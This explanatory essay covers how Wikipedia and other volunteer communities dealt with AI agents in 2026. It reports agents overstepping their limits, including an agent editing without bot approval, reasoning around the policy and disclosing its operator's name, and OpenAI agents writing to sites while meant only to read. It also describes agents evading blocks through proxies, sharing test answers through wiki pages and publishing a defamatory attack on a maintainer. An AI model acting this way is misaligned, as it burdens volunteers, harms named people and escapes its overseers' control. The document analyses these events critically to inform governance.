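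In the Betacommand case, the arbitrators described Betacommand as in effect the voice of the project to people whose images he had challenged, many of them newcomers. In 2008 his talk page had a large picture of a hand signalling visitors to stop and a message addressed to people who were there to "whine and complain". A newcomer would have needed some courage to ask a question there. Accounts of how he treated visitors differed, and neither was based on a count. Betacommand said he treated 98% of them very respectfully. Another editor who had watched the page thought that fewer than 25% of comments got a civil reply, about half got a brusque referral elsewhere, and the rest got a rude reply or were removed.

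Experienced editors could find discussions about bots unpleasant too. In May 2008, Betacommand told an editor who wanted to abolish bot approval that even his dog knew such ideas wouldn't work. Three days later, another participant warned that further incivility on the page would very likely lead to blocks. When editors stay away from such discussions, others can easily assume they don't mind what bots do.

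In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), Aaron Halfaker, Geiger and two colleagues studied how rejection affects newcomers. They sampled people who had joined English Wikipedia in different years, judged their early edits and checked who kept editing. Well-meaning newcomers had become more likely to have their work rejected and less likely to stay, which the researchers attributed partly to automated tools. These tools included programs that help people revert edits quickly, so the study doesn't show how much of the harm came from bots. The study was also observational, and newcomers whose edits were rejected may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

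In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?* (2012), Geiger, Halfaker and two colleagues tested one possible remedy by experimentally varying the standard messages that new editors received after someone rejected their work. Messages in which a named person took responsibility for the decision had better results, on several measures, than the usual impersonal ones. Bot operators can write friendly messages that name them and explain how to reach them, but they can't honestly have a bot tell a newcomer that a person read their edit.

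ClueBot NG's messages to people it has reverted include a link for reporting mistakes, and volunteers can review the reports. Its operators can also make it revert only when it is more certain, though this lets more vandalism through. Both measures can reduce later mistakes, but a newcomer who assumes that Wikipedia itself has rejected their work may leave without reporting anything.

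## What happened when an AI agent argued its own case on Wikipedia?

Older bots took no part in the arguments about them. HagermanBot could sign Sensemaker's complaint but couldn't read or reply to it. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors dealt with an AI agent that could do both. The agent, whose account was named TomWikiAssist, wrote several articles, answered editors' questions after an administrator had blocked it, and then wrote a complaint about one of the editors. This was the first time editors had blocked an account run by a self-proclaimed AI agent, according to *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026), a news round-up in The Signpost.

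### The articles and the block

TomWikiAssist was built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and wrote mostly about AI safety and long-term forecasting. Its new articles covered Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future; Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic devised; and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. The Wikipedian calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert's. Editors later turned that article into a redirect.

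The agent started editing in the first week of March, according to The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) quotes the agent's claim that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected. That claim doesn't fit the start date, because the volunteers who review new articles flagged its writing as AI-generated on 6 March.

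An editor called SecretSpectre left a standard warning on the agent's talk page that an edit looked like the work of a chatbot and might contain invented citations. The agent, which blogged as tom-assistant, discussed the warning in *Being Flagged*, a post dated 7 March (tom-assistant, 2026). It pointed out that SecretSpectre had recognised a pattern without checking the citations, but called this a reasonable way to handle a large volume of edits. It said it confirmed its references against databases of research papers, and that its real mistakes were things like wrong years and poor judgment about which subjects deserved an article. Another editor had already found citation errors in the Constitutional AI article, and the agent fixed them the same day.

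Soon after the flag, the agent replied that it was an AI. It added a notice to its user page, taking "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing of all content I add". According to the blog post, the notice should have been there from the start, so that reviewers would know what had produced the edits when they judged them. Wikipedians can sanction an operator who breaks a promise like this, but they have no similar way to hold a program to one.

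The agent had no bot approval either. When editors asked about this, it described carrying on without approval as a plausible interpretation of the rules, IBTimes UK reports. It later said it had done so because the approval process was slow, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). In a blog post, it called its handling of the policies a "motivated reasoning failure mode".

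Ellia Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The block came after the 6 March flag and before a 12 March blog post that discusses it. English Wikipedia already had a guideline against generating whole new articles with AI, so the articles would have been a problem even if the bot had been approved. Editors also tried to halt the underlying model by technical means, with mixed results.

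### The complaint on the talk page

A blocked user can normally still edit their own talk page, mainly so that they can appeal. A few days after the block, Lebleu returned to the agent's talk page to ask what the agent was for, and whether its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself.

The agent answered at length the next day. It wrote that its operator had set a general direction, but that it had chosen the articles itself and nobody had reviewed the edits before they appeared. It also gave what it said was the operator's full name. The Wikipedian notes that nobody had asked for the name, and that posting it may have broken Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing users' real identities. Editors had no easy way to tell whether the name was real or who was responsible for publishing it.

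The agent then started a section on its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in its title. It cited the civility policy because an editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot. It cited the harassment policy over the attempts to halt it, which it said interfered with a contributor's ability to take part in a discussion. It also argued that editors who kept asking who operated it were attacking a private individual, contrary to the policy on personal attacks.

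An editor with a complaint like this would usually take it to the administrators' incidents noticeboard. The agent said it couldn't post there while blocked, and asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider posting for it. An administrator then took away its access to the talk page, so the account could no longer post anywhere on English Wikipedia.

The agent's complaint about identity had some merit. Editors were entitled to ask who ran the account, because the bot policy requires a bot's user page to name its operator prominently, but a Wikipedia username is enough. According to the agent, one editor also asked for its operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts, then emailed to ask whether the operator was the one writing. If so, the editor was asking for more than the policy requires. The agent's charge of incivility was weaker, because Wikipedians wrote the civility rules to help people work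 together, and it is hard to see how those rules would protect a program.

Strictly applied, English Wikipedia's rules would have stopped the agent from answering editors' questions. The site already prohibited generative AI in talk page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 from the nonprofit Wiki Education. Lebleu was probably right to question the agent anyway, because nobody else had come forward to answer for the account.

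### The blog posts

With the talk page closed, the agent gave its side of the story on its blog. tom-assistant's *The Interrogation* (2026), posted on 12 March, again calls the block fair but complains that the editors then barely mentioned the edits and asked about the agent instead. The Wikipedian points out that the post omits the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On Wikipedia, one editor commented that the blogs "genuinely feel like the end of the Internet".

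The post's main argument is that talk pages, appeals and noticeboards are designed for somebody who can be reasoned with and who persists from one session to the next. The agent describes itself as neither quite a bot nor quite a person, so it says the policies weren't written for it.

When a person promises on a talk page to be more careful, other editors have some reason to expect a change. But an agent may start its next session with no record of the promise unless its operator has arranged for it to keep one. This makes it more important to know who the operator is and weakens the agent's objection to being asked.

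The argument about roles is less convincing. Someone who gives a program a vague instruction is still its operator. If the bot policy didn't cover agents that choose their own articles, people could avoid oversight by supervising their programs less.

### What the operator said

Gizmodo, following 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, names the agent's operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial modelling company Covexent. He had noticed that Wikipedia lacked articles on some important subjects and thought the agent could do "a decent job" of adding them. According to Malwarebytes, he told it to contribute to whatever articles it found interesting.

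Jacobs called the ban an "overreaction". He objected to the attempts to halt the agent and to the editors' efforts to find out who ran it. In an interview quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said he was surprised how upset some people got and that they seemed "quite disoriented and terrified", though he was trying to empathise with them. He also thought the community was refusing to face up to new tools, according to *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, a newsletter from the digital agency Beutler Ink.

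His motive was ordinary on Wikipedia, where anyone may write a missing article without asking, but he needed permission because he had automated the writing. In an interview with Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu explained that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person could, even a person using a language model.

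Jacobs also admitted that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. An editor who checked the public change history of the agent's code found evidence that its operator had altered the code during the dispute. Bluerasberry and his co-authors thought a person was probably controlling the account, but added that someone could easily and cheaply set up an agent to edit without further help. Outsiders can't tell how much of the conduct complaint, if any, began with Jacobs.

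One editor, quoted in The Wikipedian, thought it hardly mattered whether Wikipedians were dealing with an AI agent or a person pretending to be one, because they would respond the same way to both. That seems right for the block. The distinction matters more to anyone using the case as evidence of what agents will do when left alone, and the case is poor evidence of that.

### What was new about the case

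Many newcomers, unlike Sensemaker, don't know where to take a complaint. TomWikiAssist, whose account was only days old, cited three conduct policies, named the right noticeboard and worked out that someone else would need to file the report. Whatever part Jacobs played, a program can now produce a plausible complaint even if its operator knows none of this.

A language model can write a complaint like this quickly, but volunteers still have to read it and decide whether it has merit. Wikipedia's forums have never had to make complaints harder to file, partly because writing a long one takes a person some work. Volunteers who handle difficult disputes are already scarce, and a few dozen agents contesting their blocks could take up much of the volunteers' time even if every block was correct.

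Being able to quote policy also didn't make the agent more likely to follow it. It interpreted the bot policy in a way that let it continue without approval. People do this too, and Magioladitis did it at length, but unlike an agent, he had to stop arguing to sleep.

The agent also differed from older bots in its pace. It wrote on its blog that it had been "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian describes its speed and volume as like those of a human editor. Older bots usually attracted attention by making the same change to hundreds of pages. Reviewers noticed TomWikiAssist because of its prose, and they would have had less to notice if that prose had been less recognisable or if its operator had assigned it small changes to existing articles.

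Finally, editors had trouble establishing who was responsible. The operator of an approved bot is identified before its first edit. In this case, the program gave a name after it was blocked, and the presumed operator had not replied to The Wikipedian when it published its account. Jacobs had spoken to journalists by late March, but under the bot policy, operators are expected to answer editors on a wiki page while the problem is happening.

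### An account that ignored its warnings

On 19 March, editors at the administrators' noticeboard reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was making AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic harder to trace or block because it appears to come from home internet connections. The account stopped editing when editors confronted it, and an administrator blocked it.

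HermeneuticMind took up much less of editors' time in discussion than TomWikiAssist did. Nobody had to consider whether it had been treated fairly, because it never raised the question. But editors also learned almost nothing about it. They had no operator to question, no explanation of which edits most needed checking, and no good way to tell whether whoever ran it had other accounts.

TomWikiAssist admitted it was an AI agent soon after the first warning, and it received an indefinite block and a great deal of press coverage. An operator who followed the case might conclude that an agent should not disclose that it is one. Wikipedians could hardly have let the account continue just because it was candid, but they depend on disclosure more with AI agents than they did with older bots, which were much easier to recognise.

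### Did Wikipedia need new rules for agents?

Editors had been discussing agents at the village pump since mid-February, before TomWikiAssist made its first edit. The thread, about what protection Wikipedia had against agents, had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people by the time The Wikipedian wrote about it. Some participants were calm, but others were alarmed, including one who described the technology's existing abilities as "an existential threat to the project today".

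Some editors thought the existing rules were enough. They pointed to the policy on bot-like editing, which covers disruptive edits however someone makes them. The TomWikiAssist case supports this view, because Lebleu needed no new rule to block the agent, and even the agent accepted the reason. The approval process would probably have kept it out as well, because nobody could test a task like "write about whatever interests you" in a trial or check it for consensus.

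TomWikiAssist had argued instead that an agent is more than a bot and should therefore be able to edit outside the bot policy. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records the same claim being made at a volunteer-run chat network, where a combination of policies already prohibited agents. People kept bringing them in anyway, and several who ran them had emailed to suggest that the policy didn't apply to their software. The network's staff thought the rule already covered these programs but considered making it more explicit.

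Other editors at the village pump thought the old rules left too much out, and their best argument was that agents might be hard to detect. The approval process covers only operators who apply, and editors can block only accounts that someone has noticed. The bot policy could rely on people noticing unapproved bots because those bots were usually fast, repetitive or both. One participant was willing to bet that anyone in the thread could build an agent that would edit Wikipedia undetected.

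Discussions could be at risk too, because agents can produce any number of arguments. The ban on AI-written comments covers this in principle, but someone closing a discussion would first have to recognise which comments an AI wrote.

The two sides were partly addressing different problems. Administrators clearly had the power to remove an agent once they found it, and nothing in either of the March cases suggests that they lacked a rule. Finding agents and the people behind them was harder, and editors cannot solve that problem by repeating an existing prohibition. New wording could still help by making it harder for operators and their agents to interpret the rules in their own favor.

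### The guideline of March 2026

English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on AI writing on 20 March. Lebleu, the administrator who had blocked TomWikiAssist, proposed it with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group formed in 2023 to find and remove poor AI-written text. The old guideline had only barred people from using large language models (LLMs) to generate new articles from scratch, and many editors considered it a placeholder. Under the new one, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited".

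The ban has two exceptions. Editors can ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They can also use one to help translate articles from other language editions into English. The guideline's reason for the ban is that AI-written text often violates Wikipedia's content policies, including the requirements that readers be able to check claims against published sources and that articles contain no original research.

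The community reached this position through a request for comment. IBTimes UK and Beutler Ink both report a result of 40 to 2, while Adair describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The participants were a tiny fraction of the accounts active on English Wikipedia, but the result was very lopsided for a subject that had divided the community for years. In 2023, editors had rejected a ban as too harsh. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues report in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* that Lebleu had thought an earlier guideline unlikely to last because of these divisions, but said that "the mood was shifting".

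TomWikiAssist didn't cause the change, although the timing makes it look that way, and Beutler Ink predicts that people will remember the case as what started it. Editors had been tightening the rules since at least August 2025, when they allowed suspected AI-written articles to be nominated for deletion without the usual week of discussion. One reviewer said at the time that he was "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". Most of the AI text that worried editors came from people pasting in a chatbot's answers.

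However, agents were part of the reason for the guideline. Lebleu told Adair that it addressed problems with both people and agents using language models. An editor who finds an AI-written article no longer has to establish whether a program submitted it, whether the program was editing too fast, or who gave the program instructions, because the guideline prohibits the text itself. The rule on bot-like editing had already ruled out a similar defence.

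Experienced editors mostly welcomed the change. Hannah Clover, Wikimedian of the Year in 2024, liked its simplicity. Barkeep49 said Wikipedians cared that people wrote Wikipedia's content, but noted that the guideline still recognised some uses for language models. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, supported the idea but thought the guideline wasn't strict enough.

The guideline applies to text in articles, but an agent could move pages, change categories or revert other people's edits without writing any. Administrators would have to rely on the bot policy to stop such an agent, as they did with TomWikiAssist. The guideline also applies only to the English edition. A Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told Gizmodo that volunteers decide such policies and that other editions were still discussing the use of AI.

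### From prohibition to detection

Later measures in 2026 were mainly technical, and helped people find AI-written text that the rules already prohibited.

| Date | Measure on English Wikipedia | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Faster deletion | Editors can nominate suspected AI-written articles for deletion without a long discussion |
| 5 December 2025 | Edit filter for text | Software checks edits for signs of AI writing |
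| 20 March 2026 | New guideline | Prohibits AI-generated or AI-rewritten article content, with two exceptions |
| 16 September 2026 | Edit filter for citations | Software checks for references that may have come from an AI |
| 24 September 2026 | Paste check | The visual editor warns people who paste text carrying traces of a major chatbot |

The paste check became standard on the other language editions on 8 October. It should help with people who don't know the rule or don't realise that a chatbot's answer counts as AI-generated content. It would do little about an agent that sends its edits straight to Wikipedia's servers, as bots generally do, because it wouldn't paste anything into the visual editor. The edit filters are more relevant to agents because they examine what an account submits, but they too depend on recognisable signs that a better model or a careful operator could remove.

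In October, Lebleu was still discussing unreliable citations and changing methods of detection in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). By then the problem extended beyond hobbyists' agents. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* that agents run by OpenAI had made unauthorised edits to Wikimedia's wikis.

Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales has suggested a smaller role for agents. He told AFP in June that AI wasn't trustworthy enough to edit articles directly, but that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (*Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Such an agent would still make mistakes, and editors would have to spend time checking its alerts. But a person would decide whether anything went into an article, and an operator could describe the task clearly enough for the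 Bot Approvals Group to test it.

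## What can volunteers do when they cannot reach the operator?

The editors who dealt with TomWikiAssist had one account to block, and its operator eventually spoke to journalists. Two months later, the moderator of DseWiki, a much smaller German-language wiki about programming that anyone could edit, faced thousands of account names and had no named operator to write to. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Between May and July 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000. They were taking timed tests and used the wiki's pages to pass each other answers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own.

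### One moderator against a swarm

The agents first managed to post on DseWiki on 24 May. Nine days later, on 2 June, the moderator noticed what looked like spam and began removing it. That was quick for a site that hardly anyone used. By comparison, people took two years or more to notice that Mathbot and FrescoBot were undoing each other's links.

Agent activity rose sharply on 16 June, according to a timeline on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week, an average of roughly one every 47 seconds.

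Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, for a total of tens of hours. Even 20 hours would average almost half an hour an evening, so the work must often have taken much longer than a few minutes. The agents kept posting despite the deletions.

At the peak, the agents were adding roughly 400 pages a day, and the moderator managed to remove only about 100. The backlog grew by about 300 pages a day, which added another three evenings of work.

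The length of the peak is less clear. Business Today gives these rates for the five days after 19 June, but also reports that the edits stopped on 22 June. At that rate, the backlog would have grown by about 900 pages in three days or 1,500 in five. The five days may instead have been those leading up to the stop, which would make the higher figure about right.

At 100 pages a day, the moderator could have cleared that backlog in 9 to 15 days, but the clean-up lasted another five weeks. Many pages had probably piled up before the peak, and the moderator may also have slowed down once the agents stopped adding more.

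### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on the practice page of another wiki, UseModWiki |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | The moderator notices and starts deleting |
| 16 June | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network browse the site |
| 22 June | The agents stop editing |
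| 1–2 July | Agents make one last flurry of edits |
| Late July | The moderator finishes the clean-up |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the edits |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish their accounts |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

Most of the apparent disagreements between published accounts of these facts are easy to explain. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers counted roughly 17,000 on DseWiki and 18,000 across all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The Reuters figure is a minimum, and the 18,000 total includes other sites, such as the parody encyclopedia Uncyclopedia.

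The length of the episode depends on the starting point. TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026) puts it at about six weeks, which fits the period from the first DseWiki edits to the flurry in July. Counting from the test edits on 11 May gives about seven and a half weeks, closer to the two months in other reports. Most of the activity fell within a single week.

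If the moderator's six weeks of nightly deletions began with the surge in mid-June, they would have ended in late July, which also fits the other dates.

The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* wrongly states that nobody noticed until late August. The moderator had noticed almost three months earlier but had no audience.

It's harder to establish when OpenAI found out. The researchers, the Nightingale Collective, saw that the visits from OpenAI's network looked like a person browsing and that the edits stopped the next day. They inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing makes this likely, though the later flurry suggests that the shutdown was incomplete or that other agents had found the site.

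Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. If they are right, OpenAI knew 75 days before the public did. OpenAI did not say when it learned of the incident. A spokesperson quoted in medianet's *Programme von OpenAI kaperten deutsche Webseite* (2026) denied that the company's legal team had advised against an investigation, but that doesn't answer the allegation about executives.

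### Where could the moderator have turned?

A Wikipedia editor with this problem could have gone to the administrators' incidents noticeboard. DseWiki had no such forum, and because it isn't a Wikimedia site, the stewards who help small Wikimedia wikis have no powers there. Business Today describes one person deleting pages and mentions no appeal to anyone else.

Blocking individual accounts would have achieved little, because the agents used more than 3,700 names and made fewer than five posts under each, on average. Blocking by internet address might have worked much better, because about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. The moderator could also have complained to Microsoft or closed the wiki to new edits. Closing it would have disrupted little, since the site otherwise received about two edits a year. But a moderator does not necessarily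 control the server, and someone who thinks they are cleaning up ordinary spam has little reason to trace its source.

About half the account names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were a clue to the operator, but anyone can choose such a name, and spammers have good reason to borrow a well-known one. Even if the moderator had guessed OpenAI and been right, the company had made no commitment to answer people on DseWiki. On Wikipedia, by contrast, operators accept a duty to respond when they ask for approval to run a bot.

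OpenAI also may not have known about the edits. The agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it, and one of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, thought it extremely unlikely that the company wanted them to post. Wikipedia relies on operators to describe a bot's task before the bot starts, but an operator can't describe edits it doesn't expect its software to make.

### What stopped the agents

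Twenty days of deletions did not stop the agents, but someone at OpenAI apparently stopped them within about a day of looking at the site. The reason OpenAI's staff looked at it is not public. It could have been a complaint or the company's own monitoring.

Unlike the three conflicts between bots on Wikipedia, the DseWiki episode shows what can happen when nobody can reach the operator. The moderator spotted the problem early, the software recorded the edits, and the pages could all be removed, but the trouble continued until the operator acted. However, DseWiki also had far fewer people than Wikipedia and far more unwanted edits. A dozen moderators might have kept up with 400 new pages a day without identifying the operator.

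### A wider forum forms too late

The moderator had cleaned up the site without destroying the evidence. Von Arx and three colleagues eventually rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them, and other volunteers then used them to search elsewhere.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he was sharing new sites within hours. He belonged to Swarmchasers, a group on the chat service Discord that by 10 September had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class.

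Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Agenten*, counts more than 20 sites, including link-shortening services at several universities. The counts differ because the searchers used different criteria and were still finding sites. Most of the sites had only a handful of posts, and volunteers could not trace most of the new ones to any company. Reuters examined results from six researchers and groups and described the behaviour as, in some ways, "closer to spam" than to hacking. That description seems fair for a site with five stray messages, but it understates what happened on DseWiki, where the researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site.

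These volunteers did some of what editors do on a Wikipedia noticeboard. They pooled observations, and one person's discovery helped others recognise the same pattern. They also drew enough attention to get a response from OpenAI, which the moderator had never received. But they started more than two months after the agents had left DseWiki, so they could document the damage there but not reduce it.

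### OpenAI's explanation and its promise

OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September, a day after Reuters reported it. The company called it a case of misalignment, in which an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It said it had traditionally treated misalignment as a research question and described it in research publications, but that this had begun to change in 2026 because misalignment was causing "new types of real-world impact".

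OpenAI contrasted the wiki incident with one in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It handled the break-in as a security breach and disclosed it the next day. This may explain why the wiki incident went through a different process, but it doesn't justify leaving the site's moderator uninformed. Thousands of unwanted pages are a problem for whoever has to remove them, even without a break-in.

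The company promised to publish a framework "in the coming weeks" for reporting misalignment that appears while it trains, tests or deploys its models. It said that neither it nor the wider industry had a standard for this, and that it was still notifying others its models had affected less seriously. A few days later it announced a broader review of its agents' activity, which had so far found nothing matching the Hugging Face breach in severity or scale. According to the Reuters report carried by Euronext, it did not directly address how many sites its agents had used or why it had stayed silent for months. On 10 September, Axios still described the framework as a promise.

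Thomas Larsen, one of the four researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough. He told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like this one, and proposed expanding them.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents if their general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe cases. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the incident qualified and the 15-day period began on 21 June, the report was due by 6 July.

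These reports might not have reached DseWiki. A regulator could receive a full account on time while the moderator kept deleting pages every evening. For volunteers, the most useful part of any disclosure rule would be a duty to promptly tell the owner of an affected site and give them a contact who could stop the agents.

### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

The reports about other sites led the Wikimedia Foundation to check its own. It published the results on 5 October in a statement by Selena Deckelmann, described in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The foundation attributed three kinds of activity to agents it believed OpenAI had operated.

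The Wikimedia Foundation found edits to its wikis that no community had approved, and published a list of them. None were on pages that general readers would see, and almost all were tests. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) adds that the tests were mostly in sandboxes. A few edits were more worrying because they changed a citation tool's settings in ways that could have made it fetch data from other websites. The foundation called these "potentially malicious".

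English Wikipedia lets operators run a few sandbox tests without approval, so most of the edits would have mattered little if an identified operator had made them. But the editors who found these tests had nobody to ask what they were for or whether more were coming.

Some agents had also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for its volunteers. Others used it to write notes about their tasks. Agents had coordinated with each other on DseWiki, but the foundation saw no sign that they did so on Etherpad. It also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

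The third problem was the volume of traffic. The agents made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets people search Wikidata's facts. The foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service on 13 May. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

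The foundation's wording is cautious, and others who repeat it should keep that caution. A few hundred thousand queries could be a serious burden if they arrived within hours, but a much smaller one if spread over months. The findings support the claim that the agents added to the load, but not that they caused the outage.

Nearly five months passed between the outage and the statement. The foundation has security staff and far more resources than DseWiki, yet it started looking for OpenAI's agents only after outsiders had described them elsewhere. The foundation's volunteers could do even less. Editors can see a strange edit in a page's history, but an overloaded query service leaves no trace on talk pages or watchlists, so only people with access to the servers can investigate it.

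### Being able to tell whose agent it is

The foundation asked OpenAI to take responsibility for monitoring its agents and preventing such problems. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's complaint that AI companies were leaving the burden to "everyone else, including smaller organizations". The foundation also asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for nonprofit site owners to identify and to let those owners choose how the systems interact with their sites. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment. At a hearing the week before, senators from both parties had suggested that AI companies should be liable for damage their agents cause.

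Reliable identification would help small sites most, because they could act on it without waiting for the operator to reply. If OpenAI's agents had all used a published set of internet addresses, DseWiki's moderator could have asked whoever ran the server to block them at once. Blocking Azure addresses is less precise, because many other customers use them. Blocking account names is even less effective, because an agent can choose a new one for every post.

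Identification would also have to cover agents that a company doesn't expect to edit anything. If the label depends on agents following their instructions, it would be missing when they don't, which is when a moderator most needs it. OpenAI would have to attach the label to the network connection so that the agents could not omit it.

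## How do open-source software projects settle the same disputes?

Volunteers who run open-source software projects can usually keep an agent's work out, whereas DseWiki's moderator could remove the agents' pages only after they had appeared. Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Many projects depend on volunteers, as Wikipedia does, and let strangers propose improvements, and in early 2026 some of these proposals came from AI agents.

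### How someone contributes code

A project keeps its official code in a repository, which also stores earlier versions. Many repositories are on GitHub. Someone who wants to fix a fault copies the code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which asks the project to adopt the changes. The request has its own page, with the changed lines and a thread for comments.

Maintainers, the people with permission to change the official code, then review the request. They read the code, check the results of any automated tests, and may ask the contributor for explanations or revisions. If they are satisfied, they merge the changes into the official version. Otherwise they close the request, though the proposed code and the discussion normally stay public.

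An unchecked edit stays in a Wikipedia article, but a pull request doesn't change the software until a maintainer accepts it. A flood of poor submissions can therefore exhaust the maintainers without damaging the software, because they have to read bad code to find out that it's bad. People who sent good code also wait longer for an answer.

Wikipedia also reviews bots in advance, but its Bot Approvals Group approves a task once and the bot may then make thousands of edits, whereas open-source maintainers normally decide on every change.

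### Where a disagreement goes

A contributor who disagrees with a refusal can say so in the request's thread. If that doesn't settle the dispute, more people can get involved, much as on Wikipedia, though each project has its own process.

| Stage | Open-source project | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| First discussion | The pull request's thread | The operator's talk page |
| Wider discussion | Other maintainers, or the project's mailing list | Noticeboards and the village pump |
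| Last word within the community | The lead maintainers or a steering council | Consensus on content and bot tasks; the Arbitration Committee on conduct |
| Removing an account | Maintainers can ban it from their project; GitHub can remove it from the whole site | One administrator can block it from the whole edition |

The last row matters most for agents. A ban from one software project leaves the account free to approach every other project on GitHub.

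Open-source licences allow a contributor who loses the argument to take the code and develop a separate version. Few people may use that version, but the project's refusal doesn't stop anyone from running or publishing the change.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, has about 130 million downloads a month. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four blog posts by Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, describes what followed a routine refusal. The maintainers were already struggling with low-quality code from people using AI. They required a person to be involved in every contribution of new code and to show that they understood it.

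In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to make part of matplotlib run faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh had found the possible improvement and written it up as a "good first issue", a task that maintainers set aside for new programmers. Shambaugh writes that describing and measuring it took him longer than making the change would have, but he wanted a newcomer to learn from it.

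Shambaugh closed the request on 11 February, and his explanation referred to the agent's own website, according to Mossdorf's news report *WTF*. The agent then published an 1,100-word post, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, and it claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, the post also presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back".

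The agent linked to its attack in the pull request's thread, and Shambaugh replied there. He explained why maintainers reserve some tasks for newcomers, and said that asking about the decision would have been an appropriate first response. Personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. He also wrote that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct, and asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy.

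The agent apologised in the thread and on its blog. The attack stayed online, and the agent went on sending code to other projects.

TomWikiAssist, the agent that English Wikipedia's administrators blocked a month later, also complained about how people had treated it, but it did so on its talk page and cited the community's rules. MJ Rathbun attacked a named person on an outside blog. Matplotlib's maintainers could control their thread but could not take the post down.

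The agent had a point about the refusal, because Shambaugh had closed the request under the policy without finding a fault in the code. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have merged it anyway. Since they only worked that out afterwards, the better defence of the original decision is that the task existed to teach someone.

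### Who read what

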